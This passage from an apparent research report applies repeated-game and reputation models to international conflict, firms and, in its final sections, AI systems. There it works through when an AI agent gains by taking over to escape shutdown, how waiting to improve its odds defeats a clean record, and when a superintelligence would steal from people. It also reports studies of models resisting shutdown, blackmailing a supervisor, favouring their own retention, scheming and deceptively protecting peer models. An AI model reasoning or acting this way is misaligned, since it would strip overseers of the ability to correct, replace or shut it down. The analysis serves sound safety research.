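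Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, model any number of countries whose military strength changes at random, with odds that depend on how much each consumes, and power can shift back and forth. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads to all of them, which parallels Wiseman's result for very patient firms. Less patient countries can keep the peace more easily if they are equally strong, or if something preserves the inequality between them. Adding countries has no consistent effect, much as adding a firm could either help or harm collusion.

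Both equality and lasting inequality favour peace. A weak country, like a weak firm, can buy peace from a strong one as long as the difference in their strength lasts. Equal countries need no such payments, at least until their strengths diverge.

In Skaperdas and Syropoulos's model, patience makes conflict more wasteful even when neither side is known to be growing stronger. Winning today brings an advantage in later contests, and players who care more about the future fight harder for that advantage.

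The historical evidence doesn't settle how much patience matters. Cases such as 1914 suggest that leaders thought about future decline, but nobody can observe a government's discount factor. Leaders who worry about decline may also attack because they misjudge their rival or because war would help them at home. Powell models the last possibility with a ruling group that fights because victory improves its chances of staying in power. A settlement would be better for the country as a whole, but accepting it would weaken the ruling group against its domestic rivals.

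Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, raise a more basic objection. A theory that explains war by a commitment problem should also explain how fighting solves that problem, and the power-shift argument doesn't. In the simple model, war solves it by removing one side forever, but in many real wars both states survive and sign a peace treaty that one of them might later break. Leventoğlu and Slantchev therefore model war as a series of battles in which the states can negotiate throughout.

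Their objection implies that preventive war is less attractive than the model suggests. If the defeated state can recover, the winner's advantage is temporary, and the entrenched payoff w is smaller than assumed. The winner may face the same rising rival again a generation later.

### Preventive action against a lead in AI

Population and industry usually grow too slowly to satisfy the condition for war between moderately patient states. Some people expect AI to change the balance of power much faster. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if other governments came to believe that the United States was about to get far ahead in AI. A small lead might grow into a large one if more capable systems help build their successors.

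In the extreme case, a state could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. In this report's terms, it would be entrenched against the rest of the world. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a state uses such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that expected to be trampled might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is.

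Both of Fearon's explanations for war, private information and commitment problems, could apply. Satellites can locate a rival's data centres but can't show which programs are running there, and companies may keep their best systems to themselves. The commitment problem could be even worse. A state that breaks a treaty today may lose trade and allies, but after gaining a decisive advantage it could break its promises without fear of punishment. Other states therefore have little reason to rely on promises it makes beforehand.

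The power-shift condition rules out starting a very destructive war only if a later war would be just as destructive. Under that assumption, a war that destroys half of everything is not worth starting, because k/(1−k) equals 1 and δb − a can never exceed 1. But a state with a decisive advantage might be able to win a later war with little destruction, so it would have no need to leave its rival anything.

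Suppose that two states are evenly matched today and that war would destroy half of the resource they share. Attacking now is worth an average of 0.25 per period to the declining state. If that state expects to get nothing from the next period onwards, waiting is worth at most 1 − δ, the value of taking the whole resource today. Attacking is then better at any δ above 0.75. If the declining state is very patient, its choice depends almost entirely on how much it expects the rising state to leave it in later periods.

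Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States could convince others that it would not trample them. Their strategy, which they call restraint, requires the United States to make a credible promise about how it would use powerful AI, but not to give up the technology.

Some of the measures Patell and Guest discuss are costly signals. A government might, for example, publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. The vow works as a signal only if that damage would outweigh the gains from violating their sovereignty. If the gains are enormous, an aggressive government could also make the vow, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but those dealings might not matter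 to a state with a decisive advantage.

They also describe a "type-shift" problem. Today's leaders may sincerely intend to show restraint, but later leaders may not, and great power may change the intentions of those who hold it. Proof of good intentions today is therefore weak evidence about future intentions. This problem doesn't arise in the simple model of a rising state, where all players know each other's goals and only their strength changes.

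Their other kind of measure, the foreclosure guarantee, would make trampling very difficult or impossible. This resembles the rising state in the earlier example giving up some of its future strength. One proposal would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI systems behave. Others would change how the government uses AI or makes decisions about war. The strongest guarantees may depend on technology that does not exist yet. An outsider would also need a way to check that a guarantee was real and that the government could not remove it later.

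Patell and Guest think that credible restraint would be difficult if everyone were certain that the United States would soon gain a decisive advantage. They consider it more feasible under realistic uncertainty, where a rival may doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to trample others.

In the evenly matched case, suppose the rival would keep half of the resource unless all three fears came true, in which case it would lose everything. If it is very patient, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of losing everything is above 50 per cent. If each fear has a 70 per cent chance of coming true, given that the ones before it have, the combined chance is about 34 per cent, too low to justify an attack. At 80 per cent each, it is about 51 per cent, just high enough. Restraint might then prevent a war by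 slightly lowering one of these probabilities, even if the rival still felt unsafe.

To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to an acceptable level. Patell and Guest cite several analyses that conclude this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. But even if such an advantage is impossible, a rival that believes it is possible can start a war over it.

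More openness about AI capabilities could correct such a mistake. It could also backfire if a rival discovered that the leader was further ahead than it had thought. Outsiders may also misjudge who controls the technology. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise by the US government would reassure them only if it also covered privately owned systems.

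A lead might also be temporary, because others catch up or gain an advantage in another field. Suppose the weaker state in the evenly matched case would get half of the resource today, nothing for the next ten periods and half again forever after that. At δ = 0.99, waiting is worth about 0.45 on average, well above the 0.25 from war. At δ = 0.9 it is worth only about 0.21, so a less patient state attacks. When the loss is temporary, then, greater patience again makes peace more likely, assuming that the leader does no permanent damage in the meantime. A restraint measure would therefore have to hold for as long as the lead lasted, but no longer.

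A preventive attack on data centres might delay a rival's AI program without ending it, and the attacker would then face an angry opponent and perhaps the same decision a few years later. Such a limited attack is still more tempting than all-out war because it destroys less, at least if it doesn't escalate. A government that fears falling behind might also race ahead with its own AI, and Patell and Guest warn that it could do so recklessly.

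Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States too, though some Americans might object that it rewards adversaries, because even a war the United States was likely to win could be extremely damaging. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

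## Reputation when the relationship can end permanently

A government that wants others to believe in its restraint usually points to promises it has kept. In most of the models so far, the other players would learn nothing from such a record, because all players are assumed to know one another's goals already. Reputation models drop that assumption. One player may be of a type that always keeps its word, and the others can judge only by what it does.

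### A firm and its customers

*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses a game between a firm and its customers. In each period, the firm chooses high or low effort and a customer simultaneously chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Expensive | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm stays in business indefinitely, but each customer buys only once and cares only about that purchase. Low effort saves the firm 1 whatever the customer buys. In the earlier notation, c = 2, d = 3 and v = 1, so the threat of losing future customers can sustain high effort if δ is at least 1/2. But there is also an equilibrium in which the firm always exerts low effort and customers always buy the cheap product, and other equilibria give the firm payoffs anywhere between 1 and 2.

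Now suppose customers think there is a small chance that the firm is committed, meaning that it exerts high effort in every period no matter what. If they were certain of this, they would always buy the expensive product and the firm's payoff would be 2. This is the firm's Stackelberg payoff, the payoff it would get if it could publicly bind itself to the action of its choice.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that even with a small chance of commitment, an ordinary firm, which cares only about its profit, gets a payoff of nearly 2 or more in every Nash equilibrium if it is patient enough. Patience therefore rules out all the bad outcomes for the firm, whereas the folk theorem allows patient players almost any outcome.

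### Why the doubts run out

A customer buys the expensive product if she thinks high effort is at least 50 per cent likely, and has a "doubt" if she thinks it is less likely.

The firm's reputation is the probability customers assign to its being committed to high effort. By Bayes' rule, each time the firm exerts high effort, its new reputation equals the old one divided by the probability the customer had assigned to high effort. If she was in doubt, that probability was below 1/2, so the reputation more than doubles. A reputation that starts at 1 per cent will be above 64 per cent after six doubts, and a seventh would take it past 100 per cent, which is impossible. So if the firm always exerts high effort, customers can doubt it at most six times, however long the game lasts.

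*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives the general formula. If partners respond well whenever they think the good action has a probability above q, the number of times they doubt that it does is at most ln(r)/ln(q), where r is the initial reputation.

The doubts may come at any time, but the firm does worst if they all come first. It then gets 0 for six periods and 2 in every later one, an average of 2δ⁶. This is 1.06 at δ = 0.9, 1.88 at δ = 0.99 and 1.99 at δ = 0.999. No equilibrium can give the firm less, since it could always switch to this plan. With an initial reputation of one in a million, customers can doubt the firm 19 times, and the firm is still guaranteed 1.96 at δ = 0.999.

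Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 9* that a player who always takes the good action convinces its partners only that it will take that action again. This is enough for the firm's sales, so the firm does not have to convince anyone that it is committed.

### When the game ends before the doubts do

The argument assumes that the firm is still in business after six bad periods. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games in which the players' actions affect the probability that the game ends permanently, after which the long-lived player gets nothing. One of his examples is a central bank that a successful attack on its currency could topple. Even if the bank would have been willing to defend the currency for years, it can't prove this after it has fallen.

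Suppose Mailath's firm survives a period with probability 0.99 if the customer buys the expensive product, but only 0.1 if she buys the cheap one. Its chance of surviving six periods of doubt, in which she buys the cheap product, is then one in a million. Greater patience doesn't help, because the firm must multiply δ by 0.1 in each of those periods to account for the risk of failure. The damage depends on how high that risk is. If the survival probability were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the firm would survive all six periods about 53 per cent of the time.

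Luo's main model has no discounting. The long-lived player's payoff is the sum of what it earns in each period it survives, which is finite because there is always some risk of exit. A firm expects a total of 198 if it always exerts high effort and sells the expensive product, and about 0.11 if it always exerts low effort and sells the cheap one.

An ordinary firm could get stuck in an equilibrium where it exerts low effort in the first period and the first customer, expecting this, buys the cheap product. If the firm survives, later customers buy the expensive product whatever effort it chose in the first period, and it exerts high effort from then on because low effort would lose them. The firm's first choice affects neither its survival nor its future sales, so it has no reason to exert high effort in the first period. Its expected payoff is only 0.1 × (1 + 198), or about 20, because it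 will probably fail before it can sell the expensive product.

If the chance of surviving a cheap purchase were 0.001, the total would be about 0.2. Luo proves that such cases can be arbitrarily extreme: the payoff from commitment can be enormous and sustainable in some equilibrium, while another equilibrium gives an ordinary player almost nothing. The low-payoff equilibrium requires a small initial reputation.

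### Conditions under which reputation still works

Luo restores Levine and Fudenberg's result under two conditions. One is that keeping its word must be worthwhile for the player, given the risk of exit. For any purchase that customers might make, the firm multiplies its chance of surviving after high effort by everything it would then earn, and compares the result with the same calculation for low effort. When customers buy the expensive product, high effort is worth 0.99 × (2 + 198) = 198 and low effort 0.99 × (3 + 0.11), or about 3, so the condition clearly holds. The condition would fail if the firm's chance of surviving even a good period were below about 36 per cent, because the firm would expect too little future income to justify high effort.

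The other condition, which economists call a Markov restriction, requires customers to act the same way whenever they hold the same belief about the firm's type, whatever happened earlier. Low effort reveals that the firm is ordinary, and under this restriction customers buy only the cheap product from a firm they know to be ordinary. Low effort in the first period would then leave the firm with a total of about 0.11, even if the first customer bought the cheap product, compared with 19.8 for high effort. The ordinary firm therefore exerts high effort from the start. Customers always expect this, so the firm gets the full 198.

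The table gives the firm's equilibrium payoffs in this example.

| | Players can respond to the whole history | Customers respond only to their current beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm known to be ordinary** | 0.11 to 198 | 0.11 |
| **1 per cent chance that it is committed** | 198 in one equilibrium, about 20 in another | 198 |

The Markov restriction is strong. It rules out an odd equilibrium in which customers reward a firm that has just let them down, but it also rules out the grim trigger, which is why a firm known to be ordinary gets only 0.11 in the right-hand column. Luo defends the restriction as the weakest assumption under which reputation has a predictable value in these games. A reader who thinks real customers respond to past conduct itself, and not only to what it reveals about a firm's type, has less reason to accept the prediction of 198.

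Luo also applies the results to the chain store game, in which an established firm faces potential entrants one at a time and can fight or give way to each one that enters. If giving way is sufficiently likely to end the firm's dominance, then in the only Markov equilibrium the firm would always fight and nobody enters. Luo adds that without the Markov restriction the firm might get almost nothing, but his argument seems to have a gap, because he treats the risk of exit as already past when the firm decides whether to fight. Under his payoffs, fighting raises the chance of survival. Suppose it raises that chance from 1 to 50 per cent, and the firm can expect 198 if it survives, whichever it chose. Fighting is then worth 99 and giving way about 2, so the firm would fight. The general theorem does not have this problem, because the long-lived player's choice in the first period of the bad equilibrium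 does not affect its survival.

### Attacks that reputation cannot deter

The firm's customers don't want it to fail, but speculators who attack a currency want the central bank to give in because they profit when it does. Luo analyses this kind of conflict in detail for an authoritarian government facing revolts.

In each period the government has a certain strength, and a revolt succeeds if the share of citizens who join is at least that large. Citizens have slightly inaccurate private information about the government's strength. Those who join a successful revolt gain 1, and the government punishes those who join a failed one. Punishing also lowers the government's own payoff, so it wants a reputation for punishing.

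Suppose the punishment is three times as bad as success is good. Joining the revolt is then worthwhile only if success is at least 75 per cent likely. A citizen on the borderline treats every possible share of citizens joining as equally likely, so she gives a government with strength 0.25 a 75 per cent chance of falling. Citizens therefore revolt if they think the government's strength is below 0.25 and stay at home if they think it is above.

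Luo's theorem covers governments whose strength varies little from one period to the next. If a government's average strength is above the borderline, it survives almost every period and gets its Stackelberg payoff in the unique Markov equilibrium, but if the average is below the borderline, it almost certainly falls in the first period. Two governments with average strengths of 0.24 and 0.26 could therefore have opposite outcomes. A possible reputation for punishing doesn't help the weaker one, because the punishment it would choose to commit to isn't enough to deter the first revolt. In an earlier model by Chong Huang, which Luo cites for comparison, a policymaker's reputation prevents attacks altogether.

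In the version of the model with discounting, a more patient government commits to punishments at least as harsh as those a less patient one would choose, because it values survival more.

### When the collapse ruins the player who causes it

Kirk's working paper *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (December 2025) is about a relationship in which one party lives off the relationship and can also destroy it. In the paper's example, a powerful state, the hegemon, extracts tribute or concessions from a weaker client. The client can't leave, but it chooses how much effort to put into governing itself. Heavy extraction reduces the client's capacity to govern, and if that capacity falls too low, the client collapses permanently and the hegemon gets nothing more.

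Suppose the hegemon can take 3 every year safely, or take 10 with a 50 per cent chance that the client collapses. Taking 10 for as long as the client lasts is worth an average of 10(1−δ)/(1−0.5δ) per year. At δ = 0.7 this is 4.6, so the hegemon takes the risk. At δ = 0.9 it is 1.8, so the hegemon does better to take 3. The hegemon is indifferent between the two when δ is about 0.82.

When each risky year brings only a 1 per cent chance of collapse, the threshold rises to about 0.996. A hegemon with δ = 0.99 would therefore keep taking 10, although the client will almost certainly collapse in the end. Still, a patient enough hegemon holds back however small the yearly risk is. Patience has the opposite effect on a player that can keep trying to entrench itself. If it is patient enough, even a tiny chance of success per period will tempt it to try.

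Kirk's theorem requires that the hegemon always has a safe option and that every unsafe option has a probability of collapse above some minimum. It then adds a penalty for causing a collapse, and if that penalty is large enough, no stationary equilibrium includes any risk of collapse. The theorem assumes that failure is bad enough to deter the hegemon. It does not show that the loss of future tribute alone will always be that bad. In the example, that loss is 3δ/(1−δ), which is 27 at δ = 0.9 but only 7 at δ = 0.7.

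Kirk acknowledges that standard equilibria can include paths to collapse when the immediate gains outweigh what the relationship would yield later. His "sustainable exploitation equilibrium" is a refinement, a rule for choosing among equilibria. It considers only those in which the relationship survives, excludes any that both sides would agree to replace with another surviving one, and selects the one that is best for the exploiter from the rest. The refinement describes what restraint would look like but doesn't prove that it must occur.

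If unlimited extraction would destroy the client, in the selected equilibrium the hegemon holds back only enough to prevent collapse. For example, if the client's capacity would be 12 next year without any tribute, and the client collapses when capacity falls below 10, the hegemon can take enough to reduce capacity by 2. A hegemon that doesn't know exactly where the client would collapse could easily take too much, and the collapse would be just as permanent.

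### Who gains from the permanent change

The hegemon holds back because deviating would end its own future income, as it would for a fleet that could empty its fishery. But a speculator who helps topple a central bank loses nothing when the bank disappears, and a player that successfully entrenches itself gains permanently.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with d = 5 and p = 0.6, cooperation failed at every δ when the absorbing state gave the deviator a payoff of 5 per period. If that payoff were 0 instead, players would cooperate when δ is at least 0.43. The move is equally irreversible and equally likely to succeed in both cases.

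A threat of mutual ruin deters only someone who knows they would be ruined too. Kirk's model does not cover a hegemon that could replace the client's government with its own officials and keep collecting.

### What a good record can show

In an ordinary repeated game, a player's record of cooperation is often good evidence of how they will act in the next period, because that period is like the previous ones. The record is much weaker evidence of how they will act on a single occasion when betrayal would benefit them permanently.

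In one of Mailath's examples, customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is committed to high effort, a 20 per cent chance that it always exerts low effort, and a 79 per cent chance that it is ordinary. An ordinary firm with δ of at least 1/2 also exerts high effort, for fear of losing customers. The first period of high effort rules out the low-effort type and raises the probability that the firm is committed from 1 to 1.25 per cent. After a thousand more periods of high effort, the probability is still 1.25 per cent, because committed and ordinary firms behave identically.

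Customers are right to keep buying the expensive product. But an ordinary firm would take their money and put itself permanently beyond their reach if it got the chance and the gain was large enough. Even given the firm's long record, there would be a 98.75 per cent chance that it was ordinary.

A player's record is more informative if it includes earlier occasions on which the player would have gained from betrayal. If an ordinary player would take half of such chances, each one a player passes up doubles the odds that it is committed to not betraying. Such evidence is hard to collect when betrayal is permanent. A partner who can still consult the record has never suffered a successful betrayal, so the record can contain only failed attempts and chances not taken, and an outsider may not recognise a chance that nobody took.

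The player may also have altered the record. In Harry Pei's *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), an honest player never erases anything, but an opportunistic one may delete some of its past actions before the next partner sees them. A clean record might therefore mean only that the player deleted its bad actions. This can happen even without permanent betrayals, since in Pei's model, unlike Luo's, the chance that a player leaves the game does not depend on anyone's actions.

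The theorem of Levine and Fudenberg gives partners little protection, because it concerns the payoff of the player who has the reputation. When customers see only an imperfect sign of the firm's effort, such as the quality of a meal, an ordinary firm eventually starts to cheat now and then, and customers eventually learn that it is ordinary. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which partners can see only a limited number of past periods. The long-lived player exploits them whenever the visible part of its record is clean, because they trust it most then. It then rebuilds their trust and exploits them again, though a player whose betrayal was permanent would need to exploit them only once.

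A long-lived partner may also suspect that the other player will behave well only until the partner trusts it, and then turn on the partner. Good behaviour before that point can't refute the suspicion, because a player planning to do this would behave well too. Wolitzky gives this as a reason the reputation result can fail when both players are long-lived, even if the one building the reputation is far more patient.

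The result holds again if the players' observations of each other are noisy enough. Every sequence of observations then has some chance of occurring, so the partner gradually learns how the other player responds in situations that would otherwise never arise, including those in which the partner trusts that player. The partner needs many repetitions to learn this and has to survive each one.

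## An AI system that could put itself beyond shutdown

People who lose faith in an AI system can turn it off, just as customers can stop buying from a firm they no longer trust, as long as the system hasn't already made shutdown impossible. A system that does better by running than by stopping has a reason to remove the off switch, and that reason gets stronger as people become more likely to use the switch.

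### A chance of shutdown in every period

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this choice. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people at any task.) The agent earns a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs. While people control it, they shut it down with probability h per period, after which it earns nothing. The agent can instead take over, which Saklakov calls confrontation. It earns nothing in that period and loses a one-time amount C, but it earns 1 in every later period with no risk of shutdown. Shutdown and takeover are both permanent, and a takeover always succeeds.

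Staying under human control is worth 1/(1−δ(1−h)) in total, because the risk of shutdown reduces the agent's effective discount factor to δ(1−h). Taking over is worth δ/(1−δ) − C. The agent therefore gains by taking over if

C < δ/(1−δ) − 1/(1−δ(1−h)).

The first term on the right is the value of running forever from the next period onwards, and the second is the value of running until somebody shuts the system down. The numbers below assume a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period.

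| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Running forever, starting now | 10 | 100 |
| Running under human control | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| Most the agent would give up for security | 0.8 | 49.7 |
| Largest C worth paying, after the reward lost during the takeover | −0.2 | 48.7 |

At δ = 0.9, the agent stays under control even if C is zero, because security is worth less to it than the one period of reward it would lose by taking over. At δ = 0.99, it would give up almost fifty periods of reward to become secure. When C is zero, the threshold simplifies to δ = 1/(1+√h), which is about 0.91 for a 1 per cent chance of shutdown and 0.97 for a 0.1 per cent chance.

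Saklakov also claims that an agent with no concern for people will take over for almost any reward function. This claim is too strong by his own thresholds, because the agent with δ = 0.9 in the table has no such concern and still does better by staying.

As with the declining state, patience undermines cooperation by making it worth less. The agent's average value of cooperating falls from 0.92 per period at δ = 0.9 to 0.50 at δ = 0.99, and approaches zero as δ approaches 1, because the agent is eventually shut down. So for any positive h and finite C, a patient enough agent takes over.

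Saklakov mostly represents an aligned agent, one whose goals include human interests, as an agent with an enormous C. But a one-off penalty worth 1,000 periods of reward no longer deters the agent once δ is above about 0.9991. He also mentions a heavy loss in every period after a takeover, which is a much better safeguard because its weight grows with the agent's patience, as the gain from a takeover does.

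The model keeps h fixed whatever the agent does. But if operators shut down only systems that misbehave, a well-behaved agent faces a smaller h and has less to gain from a takeover. Fear of a takeover raises h, which gives the agent more to gain from one. At δ = 0.9, the largest C at which a takeover is worthwhile rises from −0.2 when h is 1 per cent to 3.7 at 10 per cent and 7.2 at 50 per cent. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the agent would lose nothing by taking over, because people who understood this would shut it down first. Each side then has more reason to strike because the other might, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

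People could remove the agent's motive for putting itself beyond shutdown by promising never to shut it down. This would work only if the agent believed the promise. Even then, people would have no remedy if the agent later misbehaved.

### When a takeover can fail

Saklakov leaves out failed takeovers to keep the model simple. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability p, and that people permanently shut the agent down if it fails. The attempt is then worth pδ/(1−δ) − C. At δ = 0.99 and h = 1 per cent, the largest C at which the agent would still try drops from 48.7 when success is certain to 38.8 when p is 0.9, and to 24.0 when p is 0.75. If p is below about 0.51, the agent won't try even when C is zero.

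The table gives the smallest chance of success at which an attempt with no such cost is worthwhile.

| Chance of shutdown per period | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | never worthwhile | 51% | 9% |
| 0.1% | never worthwhile | 92% | 50% |

The risk of failure strongly deters a moderately patient agent but only weakly deters a very patient one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the largest tolerable p approached 1/2 for very patient players, but here it shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1. An agent that expects people to shut it down eventually counts it as only a small loss if a failed takeover brings the shutdown forward.

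Much also depends on whether people notice a failed attempt. If they don't, the agent continues to face only the usual 1 per cent risk. At δ = 0.99, an attempt that gives up only one period's reward then needs just a 2 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 51 per cent. The agent can also try again. Reliable detection of failed attempts may therefore deter such an agent more than making success somewhat less likely.

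In Saklakov's model, the agent takes over at once or never, though he notes that this would change if waiting improved its odds. Suppose an attempt would succeed with probability 0.6 today but 0.9 in ten periods. At δ = 0.99 and h = 1 per cent, a free attempt today is worth about 59, more than the 50 from staying under control permanently. Behaving well for ten periods and then trying is worth about 82, so a clean record should again do little to reassure the operators.

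### What the model assumes about the agent

Saklakov's agent earns its reward only by running, so shutdown takes away everything it values. The usual argument that real systems would resemble this agent is called instrumental convergence. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so most goals would give a system a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent with a reason to do something may have a stronger reason not to. It may have several goals, including respect for what people want. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent can also learn from a request to shut down. If the operators seem alarmed, an agent that cares about the consequences of its actions should suspect that carrying on would do harm. In Saklakov's model, shutdown arrives at random and the agent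 learns nothing from it.

These replies work only for an agent that gives people's wishes some weight, and Saklakov's misaligned agent gives them none. The disagreement is about which kind of agent training will produce. Saklakov relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Thorstad criticises a related result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which treats every reward function that fits the training data as equally likely. On that assumption, a system that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal albino ones. Current models generalise far better, and Thorstad seems right that counting reward functions gives little evidence about which one a system will learn. But his argument doesn't establish that the learned goals will be safe.

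The model also requires goals that last. An agent won't accept a large loss today for the distant future unless it expects to have the same goals then, and a goal that covers one task ends when the task does. In *SchemeArena* (2026), adding an explicit long-term goal to the instructions of four older models raised their rates of scheming (covertly working against the operators) from 22–32 per cent to 74–81 per cent.

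Engineers often use a discount factor in training, but it need not be the δ by which the trained system weighs its own future, and the system need not have a consistent δ. Some researchers try to build agents for which the trade-off doesn't arise. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid. An agent could make the game last longer by pressing a button. The training rewarded it for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time it had, and for choosing at random between short and long games. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

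An agent like this does not trade off a longer run against a shorter one, so Saklakov's threshold doesn't apply to it. Thorstad objects that it will pass up valuable chances to keep working. If a short game offered 1 coin and a long one 100, it would collect about 50 on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown.

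### Tests of current models

Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test so far. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

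The results depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by also explaining how to comply. Resistance stayed at zero when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

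The models may instead have been trying to finish their assigned work, unsure which instruction took priority. This explanation fits the data better than a drive to survive. It doesn't refute Saklakov's argument, however, because his agent has no separate drive to survive either and keeps running for the rewards that running brings. The results with clearer prompts do show that current models give explicit instructions more weight than his misaligned agent would, but an operator would still have to foresee the conflict to write the instruction.

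Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 inferred from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and tried to blackmail him. Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he does not accept that they would resist if doing so would cause a catastrophe.

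Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers changed with the role it was given. They showed each model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and a slightly better one that might replace it. They then asked twice whether to switch, casting the model once as the current system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model wanted to keep the current system when cast as that system, and to switch when cast as the replacement.

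Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. Scores showed no steady trend between versions, with GPT-5.1 at 20 per cent and GPT-5.2 at 61 per cent. The inconsistency was greatest when the replacement was better by less than two percentage points, which left room for arguments about the cost and risk of switching. Models raised those arguments when playing the old system but dismissed them when playing the new one.

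A model might do this simply because it is arguing for whichever role it was assigned. Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as outsiders. Those judgments were closer to the ones the models gave as the replacement than to the ones they gave as the current system, so most of the distortion came from the role facing removal, though the comparison doesn't explain why.

Other variations are just as hard to interpret. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model that reasons at length before answering scored 33 per cent, while the version that doesn't scored 77 per cent. The reasoning version's score fell to 20 per cent when the prompt mentioned an evaluation, so part of the improvement may come from recognising a test. A low score isn't always a sign of good judgement either. In comparisons that used real product names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including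 some with lower scores.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, reports that all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another AI model from shutdown without being told to. Saklakov's model doesn't predict this. The AI models used deception and interfered with shutdown controls, among other methods, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They also protected themselves more when another model was present. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

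An agent that cares only about its own stream of rewards gains nothing by saving another agent. But if operators use some AI systems to watch others, saving another agent could make a takeover attempt more likely to succeed.

All of these experiments used staged situations and models that are now outdated. They are evidence that resistance to shutdown occurs and that wording can greatly change it. They don't measure how patient a model is or how large a loss it would accept, so they can't tell us which side of Saklakov's threshold any current system is on.

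### Stealing, skimming and moving to a rival

Even a system that nobody can shut down could still lose the people it depends on. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, that cares nothing for human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc. If a government could punish theft at an acceptable cost, the system would buy zinc rather than steal it. Thompson then supposes that no government is strong enough to punish the system, but that equally strong rivals control other places and people can move there.

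In each period, the system can steal or skim. Stealing takes everything people have produced and gives the system S. Skimming gives it T and takes little enough that people are better off staying than moving. If the system ever steals, people move part of their production to a rival for good, and the system gets only s in each later period. Thompson assumes S > T > s. The threat to move is credible because the rival takes less from newcomers than a thief would take from those who stayed.

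The choice has the same form as in the grim trigger, with T as the cooperation payoff, S as the deviation payoff and s as the punishment payoff. The system therefore skims if

T ≥ (1−δ)S + δs, or equivalently δ(S−s) ≥ S−T.

People can't hurt the system directly, but they can reduce its future payoffs by leaving. If S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the system skims when δ is at least 2/3. If many people can't leave and s is 3 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.86. If s reaches 4, the system steals at every δ.

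Patience restrains this system but makes Saklakov's agent more dangerous. Thompson therefore warns against designing AI systems to care only about the short term, which other researchers have proposed as a way to prevent power-seeking. Each position is correct for its own model. With the numbers used here, a system with δ = 0.5 would never accept a loss to escape a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, but it would rob people who could move away. Short-sightedness is therefore a sensible safeguard only while people can still turn the system off.

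Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because people could back it up and it would have no natural lifespan. This expectation rests on assumptions about such a system, not on measurements. A system can also lose its position while its software survives. If δ is 0.95 but a rival has a 30 per cent chance of displacing the system in each period whatever it does, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, which is just below the threshold of 2/3, so it steals.

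### When people can no longer leave

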